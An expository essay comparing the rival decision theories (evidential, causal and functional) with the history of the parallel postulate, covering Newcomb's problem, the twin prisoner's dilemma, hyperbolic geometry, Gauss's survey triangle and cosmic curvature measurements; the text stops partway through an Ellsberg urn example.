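# Non-Euclidean geometry and the question of whether the right decision theory depends on the environment

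## The decision theories and the problems that divide them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is not certain what its choice will lead to. Most decision theorists agree that the agent should give each possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome, weight the numbers by probability, and take the option with the highest total. They disagree about which probabilities to use, and this has produced rival theories, each with examples in which the others seem to recommend bad choices. Geometry once had a similar dispute. For two thousand years mathematicians tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate (equivalent to saying that exactly one parallel to a line passes through a point off it), and they stopped only after finding consistent geometries in which the postulate fails. The question then became which geometry fits a given space. Some writers think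 the dispute over decision theories can end the same way, with each theory right for only some environments.

Kendiukhov makes the comparison with geometry in the title of *The Fifth Fourth Postulate of Decision Theory*, an essay that opens with János Bolyai, one of the mathematicians who gave up the parallel postulate. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the economist Ken Binmore (2017) had already likened the postulate to something else, an axiom of Leonard Savage, whose system is a standard foundation for reasoning with probabilities and utilities. Binmore concludes that axioms have to suit the environment in which people apply them. Savage's axioms underlie the present dispute, in which the theories all tell an agent to maximise expected utility but disagree about what it should expect.

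An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the basic vocabulary. Someone about to go for a long walk thinks rain is 60% likely and must decide whether to bring an umbrella. Her possible *acts* are bringing it and leaving it. The *states* are rain and no rain, the ways the world might be that affect the result but are outside her control. An act and a state together produce an *outcome*, such as being dry but encumbered. A *utility* is a number that measures how much she wants an outcome.

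| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Leave umbrella | 0 | 10 |

The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by probability. Taking the umbrella comes to 5. Leaving it comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

These numbers must represent more than a ranking. If we replace 5, 0 and 10 with 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes stay in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that the numbers are usually set by offering lotteries. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Her utility for Bangkok is then three quarters of the way from her utility for Amsterdam to her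 utility for Cardiff. In the problems below, dollars stand in for utilities.

### One formula, three weights

The walker gave rain the same weight whichever act she was considering. That will not always do. A student who believes that studying raises her chance of passing an exam should give "pass" more weight when she evaluates studying than when she evaluates a night off. So the general formula lets the weight vary with the act:

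value of A = sum over all states S of (weight of S, supposing A) × (utility of A and S together)

The two older theories, evidential and causal decision theory, disagree about how to suppose that an act is performed. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, took supposition as the basic notion and proved that one set of axioms, governing what an agent believes and prefers under a supposition, can provide a foundation for both theories. On his account, they agree about value but disagree about the "epistemic perspective" from which to evaluate an act.

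**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** ranks options by how good the news would be that one had taken them. Its weight is the ordinary conditional probability:

weight of S = P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A)

When the agent supposes the act, any state that tends to accompany it gets more weight, regardless of why the two go together.

**Causal decision theory (CDT)** ranks options by what each would cause. Its weight is the probability of S under a causal supposition, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes with an operator called "do":

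weight of S = P(S | do(A))

One formulation of causal decision theory starts from a diagram of what causes what. The agent sets the act to A and recalculates only the probabilities of things downstream of the act, so earlier events keep the probabilities they had. Other formulations use the probability of the conditional "if I did A, S would obtain", or build the causal facts into the states themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the versions give equivalent advice wherever their background assumptions hold.

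**Functional decision theory (FDT)** is much younger. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, rank options by what would follow if the agent's decision procedure, wherever anything runs or models it, returned that option:

weight of S = P(S | do(the procedure returns A))

An FDT agent performs the same surgery as a CDT agent, but on a different variable. She imagines a computation coming out differently, along with everything that depends on it, whereas a CDT agent imagines her body moving differently. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. If one displays 7336, the other will too, barring a fault, though neither influences the other. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence* and treat causal dependence as a special case of it.

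FDT's disadvantage is that the weight it gives each outcome is harder to define. If a procedure returns A, it does so as a matter of logic, so an agent who supposes that it returned B supposes something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares get around this by assuming that the agent already has a correct graph of what depends on the procedure's output. Pearl explains how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, nobody had a comparable method for graphs that also include logical dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

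### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the case in which these weights differ, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take it alone, and nothing if the forecast was that she would take both. The predictor has since left, and the agent knows all of this.

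| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let p be the predictor's accuracy, the probability that the forecast matches the agent's choice, whatever that choice is. An agent who follows EDT treats her act as evidence about the forecast, so she gives a match weight p and a miss weight 1 − p.

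One box: p × 1,000,000

Both boxes: p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

Taking one box has the higher expected value when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, or when p is greater than 0.5005. (The forum post *The Expected Value Approach to Newcomb's Problem* gives the same break-even point.) The predictor only has to be a twentieth of a percentage point more accurate than a coin flip, because the prize for being a predicted one-boxer is a thousand times the sum left behind. At an accuracy of 99%, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

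P(S | A) is undefined when P(A) is zero, because its definition divides by P(A). An agent who is already certain that she will take both boxes gives one-boxing a probability of zero, so EDT cannot evaluate it. Yudkowsky and Soares have EDT leave acts of probability zero out of the comparison, so this agent takes both boxes. Against a reliable predictor, EDT recommends taking one box to anyone who is not already certain of taking both.

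An agent who follows CDT reasons that her act cannot affect the forecast, because it has already been made. She therefore uses the same probability q that the opaque box is full when evaluating each act.

One box: q × 1,000,000

Both boxes: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes comes out exactly $1,000 ahead for every value of q. The comparison does not depend on the accuracy p, so the advice would be the same even with a perfect predictor. The conclusion does not require probabilities, because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column of the table. Decision theorists say that taking both boxes *dominates* taking one.

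FDT also recommends one-boxing here, with the same values as EDT, $990,000 and $11,000, but for a different reason. The predictor has a model of the agent's decision procedure. If the procedure returns "one box", the model's output changes with it, so the opaque box is very probably full. This reasoning applies only if the predictor's accuracy comes from modelling the procedure. If she relied instead on a trait that merely tends to accompany one-boxing, an FDT agent would hold q fixed and take both boxes. An FDT agent would smoke in the smoking lesion problem for the same reason, since a common cause links smoking to cancer there.

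Nozick remarked that nearly everyone finds the answer to this problem obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it is (cited in Benford 2010). Benford, who wrote several papers with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb himself would have taken the one box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.

Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the appeal of two-boxing with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for you. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or holds the million. You therefore know her advice before she gives it, and it seems perverse to ignore advice from someone who knows more than you do and wants you to do well. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million and nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand, and by stipulation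 money was all that any of them wanted. The friend compares two acts with the contents of the box held fixed, while one-boxers compare two groups of people who found different contents. Both comparisons are correct, and the two sides disagree about which should guide a choice.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The conflict can arise without a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does. The two cannot communicate. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

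The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with "the copy cooperates" in place of "the predictor forecast one box". The philosopher David Lewis pointed out the equivalence in 1979. An EDT agent cooperates whenever the chance that the two choices match exceeds 0.5005, and against an exact copy that chance is close to 1. A CDT agent defects, since nothing she does affects the other room and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever happens there. Her copy reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on CDT calls cooperating "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it would be a good sign but that this is not a reason to do it. An FDT agent cooperates because both players are running the same procedure, so its output will be the same in both rooms.

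The threshold of 0.5005 is specific to these payoffs. Schwarz's version uses prison terms: five years each if both confess, one year each if both stay silent, and, if only one confesses, eight years for the silent prisoner and none for the other. With an 80% chance that the partner chooses alike, confessing has an evidential expected utility of −4 and silence −2.4, so EDT recommends silence. EDT's break-even point is a match probability of two thirds. CDT recommends confessing whatever the match probability. To apply FDT, the agent must also know how much of the resemblance comes from a shared way of deciding and how much from, say, a similar upbringing that leaves the two deliberations independent.

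### Environments with predictors, with copies and with neither

Most choices involve nothing of the kind, and in those choices the three weights are equal. In the umbrella example, people who carry umbrellas do meet more rain than people who don't, but the walker has already seen the forecast, so she learns nothing more about the weather from reaching for her umbrella. P(rain | take) is therefore still 0.6. The causal weight is also 0.6, because umbrellas do not cause rain. The third weight is the same, because the clouds neither run nor model her decision procedure. All three theories assign 5 to taking the umbrella and 4 to leaving it.

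Yudkowsky and Soares show that the three formulas give the same answer if everything that correlates with the act does so because the act causes it, even when the act and the state are not independent. Schwarz's student, for example, is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. With his utilities, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has −0.6. If studying causes the difference in her chances, CDT and FDT use the same probabilities as EDT, 0.9 and 0.2.

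An even plainer example, from Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), is a robot vacuum cleaner on a grid that can move in four directions or suck up dirt. Its designer can use EDT, the simplest of the theories, without modeling causes, because the robot's actions correlate only with their own effects.

An *environment* is the kind of world in which an agent chooses. What matters here is whether it contains *predictors*, which forecast the agent's choice and act on that forecast before the agent chooses, or *copies*, which run the same decision procedure as the agent and so make the same choice.

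| Environment | Example | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a predictor | Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| With a copy | Prisoner's dilemma against a twin | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| With neither | Umbrella | Take it | Take it | Take it |

The bottom row is slightly oversimplified. A world without predictors or copies can still contain a common cause that ties an act to a bad outcome, as in the smoking lesion, and there EDT gives a different recommendation from the other two theories. Measured by average utility gained, EDT does better than CDT in Newcomb's problem and worse in cases like the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a person could in principle outperform both theories by following CDT on some days and EDT on others, and they count this against both as accounts of rationality. Someone who takes the comparison with geometry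 seriously can accept this observation but deny that it is an objection, since a surveyor can correctly use one geometry for a field and another for an ocean.

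## How the dispute over the parallel postulate ended

Euclid began the *Elements*, around 300 BCE, with five postulates that he asked readers to grant before he proved anything. Some are simple permissions, such as permission to draw a straight line between any two points. The fifth is a longer claim about two straight lines crossed by a third. If the interior angles on one side of the third line add up to less than two right angles, the two lines will meet on that side when extended far enough.

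The version with a single parallel appears in the commentary by Proclus, a fifth-century CE philosopher. John Playfair adopted it for his 1795 edition of Euclid, according to *From Euclid to Riemann and Beyond* (2019). Given Euclid's other assumptions, both versions are also equivalent to the claim that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees.

### Why it looked like a theorem

Euclid gave readers reasons to suspect that the postulate could be proved. He proved its converse as a theorem, and he proved 28 propositions before using the postulate. Papadopoulos and Théret (2026) report in *Johann Heinrich Lambert's memoir "Theorie der Parallellinien"* that both facts troubled readers from Proclus to Lambert in the eighteenth century. Nobody could check the postulate by drawing, because if the two angles add up to slightly less than two right angles, the lines should meet too far away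 to fit on any sheet of paper. Proclus pointed out that some curves, such as hyperbolas, approach a line forever without touching it, and he wanted an argument that two straight lines never do this.

By 1888 the French mathematician Georges Brunel had listed 134 attempts to prove the parallel postulate. John Wallis's attempt, from a 1665 lecture, shows how they tended to fail. He derived the postulate from the seemingly harmless assumption that any triangle has copies of every size with the same angles. That assumption is equivalent to the postulate, so anyone who doubts one should doubt the other. G. S. Klügel examined many attempts in his 1763 dissertation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Geometry*, he concluded that they were all faulty and that Euclid had been right to make the statement an axiom.

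Almost nobody doubted that the postulate was true. As late as 1837 the mathematician William Rowan Hamilton wrote that no candid and intelligent person could doubt it. Geometers had therefore been arguing only about how to prove it. In the dispute over decision theories, however, one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about the right answer to Newcomb's problem.

### Saccheri and Lambert look for a contradiction

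One way to prove a statement is to assume it is false and derive something impossible. Girolamo Saccheri, a Jesuit professor at Pavia, tried this with the parallel postulate in a 1733 book, and Lambert did the same in a memoir he wrote in 1766.

Lambert considered a four-sided figure with three right angles and asked what the fourth angle could be. If it is a right angle, the parallel postulate follows. If it is obtuse, two lines perpendicular to the same line eventually meet, and by symmetry they meet on both sides. That contradicts the principle that two straight lines cross at most once. (It does happen on a globe, where any two meridians cross the equator at right angles and meet at both poles.) Lambert then had to rule out an acute fourth angle.

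He could not do it, but he derived a great deal in trying. Under the acute-angle hypothesis, the angles of every triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. The shortfall, called the *defect*, is proportional to the triangle's area. Two triangles with the same angles therefore have the same size, so scale models are impossible.

Another consequence is an absolute unit of length. In Euclid's geometry an equilateral triangle has angles of 60 degrees whether its sides are a centimetre or a kilometre long, so nobody can explain how long a metre is without referring to a physical object. Under the acute-angle hypothesis the angles shrink as the triangle grows, and each angle corresponds to exactly one side length. One could communicate a unit of length in a letter by naming an angle. Lambert found this so attractive that he thought it might make people wish the hypothesis were true. Carl Friedrich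 Gauss, who noticed the same thing in 1816, suggested using the side of the equilateral triangle whose angles are just under 60 degrees as the unit.

Lambert also compared the areas of triangles with those on a sphere. If a spherical triangle has angles α, β and γ in radians (so that π is 180 degrees) and the sphere has radius r, then

area = r² × (α + β + γ − π)

If r is replaced by r times the square root of −1, then r² changes sign:

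area = r² × (π − α − β − γ)

Under the acute-angle hypothesis, a triangle's area is proportional to its defect, the amount by which its angles fall short of 180 degrees. Lambert suggested that the hypothesis might hold on an "imaginary sphere", but he did not pursue the idea. His memoir ends with several sketched refutations of the hypothesis, most of which he admitted were unsuccessful.

Saccheri had found many of the same theorems, but he claimed a refutation when he reached a proposition he called "repugnant to the nature of the straight line". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nineteenth Century Geometry* objects that his idea of a straight line's nature came from Euclidean geometry, so he was assuming what he needed to prove. He treated a surprising theorem as a contradiction, but a contradiction would have required proving both a statement and its negation.

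### Bolyai and Lobachevsky keep the theorems

In the 1820s Nikolai Lobachevsky in Russia and János Bolyai in Hungary independently began to treat such theorems as descriptions of a geometry, now called *hyperbolic geometry*, rather than as steps towards a refutation. Lobachevsky lectured on it in Kazan in 1826 and began publishing in 1829, and Bolyai published in 1832. Gauss had been working in the same direction since the 1790s but kept quiet for fear of scandal.

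In hyperbolic geometry, many lines through a point Q never meet a given line that does not pass through Q. Two of them, one on each side of the perpendicular from Q to the given line, are boundary lines, which approach the given line forever without reaching it. Any line through Q that tilts more steeply towards the given line meets it. The angle between a boundary line and the perpendicular is nearly a right angle when Q is close to the given line, and it shrinks as Q moves away. In a small enough region the two boundary lines therefore almost coincide, and the geometry is almost Euclid's. So people who had only measured small triangles could be living in a hyperbolic space without knowing it.

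Bolyai gave the name *absolute geometry* to what is left when the parallel postulate is removed from Euclid's system. Its theorems hold in both Euclidean and hyperbolic geometry, and they include all 28 propositions that Euclid proved before he used the postulate. For example:

- Two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match.
- The base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal.
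- Any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third.
- If two lines make equal alternate angles with a line that crosses them, they never meet.

Absolute geometry also includes Saccheri's theorem that if the angles of one triangle add up to 180 degrees, the angles of every triangle do. The theorems of absolute geometry hold in both Euclidean and hyperbolic geometry, much as EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend the same act in the umbrella problem. Someone who needs only these theorems never has to choose between the two geometries.

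Bolyai and Lobachevsky had not shown that their geometry was free of contradictions. They had derived many theorems without finding a contradiction, as had Saccheri and Lambert before them, but a later theorem could still produce one. Lobachevsky argued that any contradiction in his geometry would have a counterpart in Euclid's, because the equations for his triangles correspond closely to the standard equations for triangles on a sphere. Few people accepted the new geometry before the 1860s, when a simpler argument became available.

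### A hyperbolic plane inside a circle

Eugenio Beltrami published the argument in 1868, and Felix Klein developed it in 1871. It begins with a circle in Euclid's plane and gives the words of hyperbolic geometry new meanings. A "point" is any point strictly inside the circle. A "line" is a chord without its endpoints, which lie on the circumference and so are not "points".

Through any two points inside a circle there is exactly one chord, as Euclid's postulates about lines require. They also require that one can extend a line indefinitely, and a chord looks too short for that. The solution is to change how distance works. Let a chord run from A to B, with points P and Q on it in the order A, P, Q, B. Define

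distance from P to Q = ½ × ln[(AQ × PB) / (AP × QB)]

where the lengths on the right are ordinary ones and ln is the natural logarithm. If P is the centre of the circle and Q is halfway to the edge, the distance comes to 0.55. It is 1.47 if Q is 90% of the way out, 2.65 at 99% and 3.80 at 99.9%. Each extra nine adds about 1.15, so someone who walks outwards in steps of constant length never arrives at the edge. "Angle" needs a new definition too, and two chords that look perpendicular on paper usually are not perpendicular in the new sense.

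Coordinates make it easy to count the parallels. Let the circle have radius 1 and centre (0, 0), let the given line be the horizontal diameter, and let Q be the point (0, ½). A chord through Q with slope m has the equation y = ½ + mx, so it would reach the height of the diameter at x = −1/(2m). This point is inside the circle only if m is greater than ½ or less than −½. Infinitely many chords through Q have slopes between those values, and all of them miss the diameter. The chords with slopes of exactly ½ and −½ meet the diameter at its ends, on the circumference, and are the two boundary lines that Bolyai and Lobachevsky described.

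Chords therefore satisfy all of Euclid's assumptions except the parallel postulate. This makes possible a proof of *relative consistency*, which shows that one theory is free of contradiction if another is.

1. Translate each axiom of hyperbolic geometry into a statement about the inside of a circle. Each translation is a theorem of Euclidean geometry.
2. Suppose that somebody derives a contradiction from the hyperbolic axioms, such as that some pair of lines both meets and does not meet.
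3. Translate that derivation line by line. Every inference remains valid, because a sound proof depends on how the axioms relate its terms and not on what the terms mean.
4. The result is a derivation, within Euclidean geometry, that some pair of chords both meets and does not meet.

So if hyperbolic geometry contains a contradiction, Euclidean geometry does too. If Euclid's other postulates implied the parallel postulate, hyperbolic geometry would contain both the postulate and its negation, so Euclidean geometry would also be inconsistent. All the attempts Brunel counted to prove the postulate from the others could therefore have succeeded only if Euclidean geometry were inconsistent.

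The argument shows that if Euclid's geometry is consistent, then so is Lobachevsky's. The converse is also true, because Bolyai and Lobachevsky had found a curved surface in three-dimensional hyperbolic space on which Euclid's plane geometry holds. These results do not prove that either geometry is consistent outright. In 1899 David Hilbert went further by giving points numerical coordinates, which reduced the consistency of geometry to that of arithmetic.

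Some philosophers complained that the new geometers had kept words like "straight" but changed their meaning without saying so. Euclid certainly didn't think of a straight line as a chord whose length is measured with an unusual ruler. The complaint doesn't affect the consistency proof, which works whatever the words mean, but it leaves open whether a hyperbolic line could be straight in the sense that matters for physical space. Work on curved surfaces offered a better way to think about that question.

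### Curvature, constant and variable

Gauss had found in the 1820s that one can measure how curved a surface is without leaving it. A sheet of paper rolled into a cylinder looks curved from outside, but distances and triangles on the paper stay the same, so its curvature in Gauss's sense is still zero. A sphere of radius R has curvature 1/R² everywhere, so no one can flatten a piece of it without stretching or tearing it.

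Suppose that a surface has the same curvature K everywhere, and that the sides of a triangle on it are the shortest paths between its corners. If the triangle has area F, then

α + β + γ − π = K × F

Suppose a triangle on a sphere of radius R has one corner at the north pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other. All three angles are right angles, because the two sides from the pole are meridians, which cross the equator at right angles, and they are 90 degrees apart at the pole. The angles add up to 270 degrees, which exceeds 180 degrees by 90 degrees, or π/2. The triangle covers an eighth of the sphere's total area of 4πR², so its area F is πR²/2. Multiplying F by the curvature K = 1/R² gives π/2, which agrees with the formula.

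If the curvature K is zero, the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees, as in Euclid's geometry. If K is negative, the sum falls short of 180 degrees by an amount proportional to the triangle's area, as Lambert had found. Because the shortfall cannot exceed 180 degrees, or π radians, no hyperbolic triangle can have an area greater than π/|K|.

| | Hyperbolic | Euclidean | Elliptic |
|---|---|---|---|
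| Curvature | Negative | Zero | Positive |
| Parallels through a point off a line | Infinitely many | One | None |
| Angles of a triangle | Less than 180° | 180° | More than 180° |
| Triangles of the same shape but different sizes | No | Yes | No |

Klein gave the name *elliptic* to a geometry closely related to that of the sphere, in which any two lines meet. Some theorems of absolute geometry therefore fail in it, including the theorem that two lines are parallel if a third line crosses them at equal alternate angles.

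In a lecture at Göttingen in 1854, Bernhard Riemann extended Gauss's curvature to spaces of any number of dimensions. He derived the curvature from a rule for the distance between neighbouring points, and this rule can differ from place to place. A figure can move around freely without changing its size or shape only if the curvature is the same everywhere. The three geometries in the table have constant curvature and are special cases of Riemann's scheme. In the general case the curvature varies, and a triangle's angles depend on its location as well as its size. Close enough to any point, however, all these spaces are approximately Euclidean.

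Riemann suggested that the measurable properties of physical space might depend on the forces acting in it, and he hoped his framework would keep inherited assumptions from limiting physicists. Albert Einstein used Riemann's framework in 1915 for the general theory of relativity. In that theory, space and time are curved together, and matter and energy determine how the curvature varies. Physicists who use the theory calculate the curvature of each region from what it contains, all within one mathematical framework, so they don't have to choose between Euclid's geometry and Lobachevsky's once and for all.

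### Measuring physical space

Bolyai and Lobachevsky had both concluded that only observation could decide which geometry describes physical space. Lobachevsky proposed a triangle with one corner at the star Sirius and the other two at the Earth's positions six months apart, as *Einstein's Dream* (2012) recounts. No one can measure the angle at Sirius, but the two angles at the Earth are enough to set a limit. If they are A and B, and the unknown angle at the star is S, then

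180° − (A + B) = S + defect

In Euclidean space the defect is zero, so the left-hand side equals S, which gets smaller for more distant stars. In hyperbolic space the left-hand side also includes a positive defect, so it cannot approach zero, however distant the star. Since S cannot be negative, the defect is at most the left-hand side. But in the 1820s such angles were smaller than the errors of the instruments, so Lobachevsky's results were inconclusive.

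A better-known story concerns Gauss, who surveyed the kingdom of Hanover. His largest triangle connected the summits of the Brocken, the Hohehagen and the Inselsberg, and its longest side was about 105 km. After Gauss's death, his friend Wolfgang Sartorius von Waltershausen reported that Gauss had cited this triangle as evidence that the parallel postulate is at least approximately true. In 1972 the historian Arthur Miller called the story a myth arising from a misreading of Gauss's work on curved surfaces. In a detailed 1984 study, Ernst Breitenberger made the more serious objection that Gauss's calculations assumed space was Euclidean and so could not test whether it was.

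Scholz defends the story in *C.F. Gauß' Präzisionsmessungen terrestrischer Dreiecke*. He notes that Miller never mentioned Sartorius's report and refuted a misreading that no informed historian had made. He accepts Breitenberger's point that no one can learn about the surrounding space from measurements confined to a surface. But Gauss's lines of sight went through the air from summit to summit, so they formed a triangle of light rays in space. If the angles of that triangle had not added up to 180 degrees, nearly the whole discrepancy would have appeared in the angles Gauss measured.

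Because the Earth is round, the recorded angles of the triangle should have added up to 14.853 arcseconds more than 180 degrees (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The recorded excess was 14.211 arcseconds, and measurement error could explain the gap of 0.642. No calculation in Gauss's own hand shows him using this gap to test Euclid's geometry. Scholz relies instead on Sartorius and on a change during the 1820s in what Gauss told his correspondents about the question. This evidence makes a deliberate check plausible but does not prove that one took place.

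Whatever Gauss intended, the triangle was far too small to reveal much. The gap is about 1/23 of the excess due to the Earth's roundness, so it would correspond to a curvature of space about 1/23 that of the Earth's surface. The radius of curvature would be roughly 30,000 km, nearly five times the Earth's radius. Gauss's instruments would not have detected hyperbolic space with a much larger radius than that.

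Cosmologists now measure the curvature of space with a triangle that stretches across the observable universe. Its base is the typical physical size of the hot and cold spots in the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe. Physicists can calculate that size, and the triangle's angle at the observer is the angle it spans in the sky. At a given distance, the same base spans a smaller angle in hyperbolic space than in Euclidean space. Researchers express the result as a number, Ωk, that describes the average curvature of space on the largest scales. Zero means space is flat, and by convention a positive Ωk means negative curvature, as in hyperbolic geometry.

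The background radiation alone cannot determine the curvature of space, because a change in curvature can look much like a change in the universe's expansion rate. A map of galaxies helps separate the two. The largest such map comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona, and the typical spacing of galaxies in it provides another standard length.

- From the background radiation alone, *SPT-3G D1* (2025) gives Ωk = −0.0085 ± 0.0048, which leans towards positive curvature.
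- From DESI's standard length alone, *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* (2025) gives 0.021 ± 0.040, which is consistent with flat space.
- From both together, *SPT-3G D1* gives 0.0027 ± 0.0012, which leans towards hyperbolic space by a little over two standard errors.

Results from 2026 also lean towards hyperbolic space, without establishing it. In February, *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) put the combined data about 2.4 standard errors from flat, though the figure falls below two with a different statistical treatment of the background radiation. In June, *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) still found a preference of about two standard errors. In September, *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) reported a preference in the same direction, using a method that assumes much less about how the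 universe expanded.

Physicists usually want five standard errors before they claim a discovery. *It's All Ok* (2025) traces the preference for curvature to a small disagreement about the expansion rate. If space is flat, the galaxy data favour a slightly higher rate than the background radiation does, and an Ωk of about 0.002 removes the disagreement. An unnoticed error in either set of data could therefore look like curvature, which is a specific reason for caution. If Ωk were nevertheless 0.0027, space would have a radius of curvature of roughly 270 billion light-years.

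### Three questions that had been one

Before the nineteenth century, "Is the parallel postulate true?" seemed to be a single question, because geometers believed that there was only one geometry, that its axioms were evident and that it described the space around them. It has since split into three questions, with different kinds of answer. Anyone who hopes the dispute over decision theories will end the same way has to decide which of the three is like the question "Which decision theory is correct?"

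No one can prove the parallel postulate from Euclid's other postulates unless Euclidean geometry is inconsistent. Beltrami's disc shows this, and no measurement of space could change it.

In pure mathematics, the parallel postulate is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic ones. As Clarke-Doane points out in *Objectivity and Evaluation*, someone who asks which are the genuine lines will learn only how people use the word "line".

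Whether the parallel postulate is true of physical space is a question for measurement, although Henri Poincaré and later Hans Reichenbach argued that measurement can answer it only after people adopt a convention about what counts as a rigid rod or a straight ray. Under the conventions physicists normally use, the answer depends on place and scale. General relativity implies that the postulate is not exactly true near massive bodies. Averaged over the largest observable distances, space is so nearly flat that the data do not yet settle whether Euclid's geometry or Lobachevsky's describes it better.

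## The case for matching each decision theory to an environment

The parallel postulate led to three questions, and only the one about physical space has an answer that depends on location. The environment-relative view treats "Which decision theory is correct?" as the same kind of question, with each theory right for some environments and none right for all. An argument for this view modeled on the history of geometry needs three premises.

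1. Each of the rival theories is consistent, so logic alone cannot eliminate any of them.
2. The theories share a core of principles and differ over one further assumption.
3. Facts about an agent's world, which she can investigate, settle which version of that assumption is right for her.

### One set of axioms for two theories

The best support for the first two premises is the theorem in Joyce's *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*. A representation theorem shows that anyone whose beliefs and preferences meet certain conditions ranks her options as if she had assigned probabilities and utilities and used them to calculate expected utility. One such condition is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. The theorem supports the rule "maximise expected utility", which sounds arbitrary on its own, by deriving it from conditions that sound more like common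 sense.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker had already proved a theorem of this kind for EDT, but CDT had only theorems adapted from other systems. The philosopher Allan Gibbard adapted Savage's axioms by adding two conditions, one of which requires the agent to be certain that the states do not depend on what she does. Brad Armendt adapted a system by Peter Fishburn, which assumes that for any two events there is some act that would make the first preferable to the second. Joyce objects that this would require an act that makes an asteroid ending all life preferable to a thousand years of peace.

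His own theorem begins with beliefs and preferences under a supposition, and it leaves open what kind of supposing the agent is doing. Without the technicalities, the axioms require the following:

- Supposing something she is already certain of changes nothing.
- When she supposes C, she treats C as certain.
- Her beliefs and preferences under a supposition obey the same rules as her actual ones.
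- Supposing never changes how much she values a completely specified outcome.
- When she compares prospects under different suppositions, her comparisons are transitive and her preferences fit her beliefs.

An agent who meets these conditions has exactly one set of probabilities under suppositions, and a utility scale that is unique except for its zero and unit. She evaluates acts with the general formula that EDT and CDT share, and the conditions leave only its weights unspecified.

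Joyce's axioms give EDT if we add a condition that makes the weights ordinary conditional probabilities, and CDT if we add whatever conditions we think causal supposition obeys. The axioms correspond closely to absolute geometry, and the extra condition to the parallel postulate or its denial.

The theorem even repairs a defect in EDT, which otherwise cannot evaluate an act that the agent is certain she will not perform. Joyce's framework allows evidential theorists to use a *Rényi–Popper measure*, which takes conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. With such a measure, an agent who has irrevocably decided to take the extra thousand can still judge that refusing it would have been better news.

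So the second premise holds for EDT and CDT. The first also holds, but it is less significant than it was in geometry. A theory that gives every option a single number and recommends the option with the highest number cannot both recommend and forbid an option in the same situation. That kind of consistency is easy to achieve, since a rule that always recommends the option with the lowest number has it too. The consistency of hyperbolic geometry was surprising because mathematicians had expected a contradiction for centuries, whereas few people on either side of Newcomb's problem expect the other side's theory to contradict itself.

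FDT fits Joyce's framework less easily. A probability function must give zero to anything logically impossible, but supposing C must give C a probability of one, so the framework rules out the impossible suppositions that FDT seems to need. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that FDT meets Joyce's constraints. It can if the agent's model treats the procedure's output as an open question, so for FDT the first two premises depend on the unsolved problem of how to draw its graph.

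### What the agent can foresee

The third premise is harder to support. Binmore defends something like it for a different part of decision theory, where he criticizes Savage's *sure-thing principle*. If two bets pay the same when some event happens, the principle requires an agent's preference between them to depend only on what they pay when the event doesn't happen.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn problem shows what this rules out. In Binmore's version, the urn contains 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and each of four bets pays a prize for certain colours.

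| | Red | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

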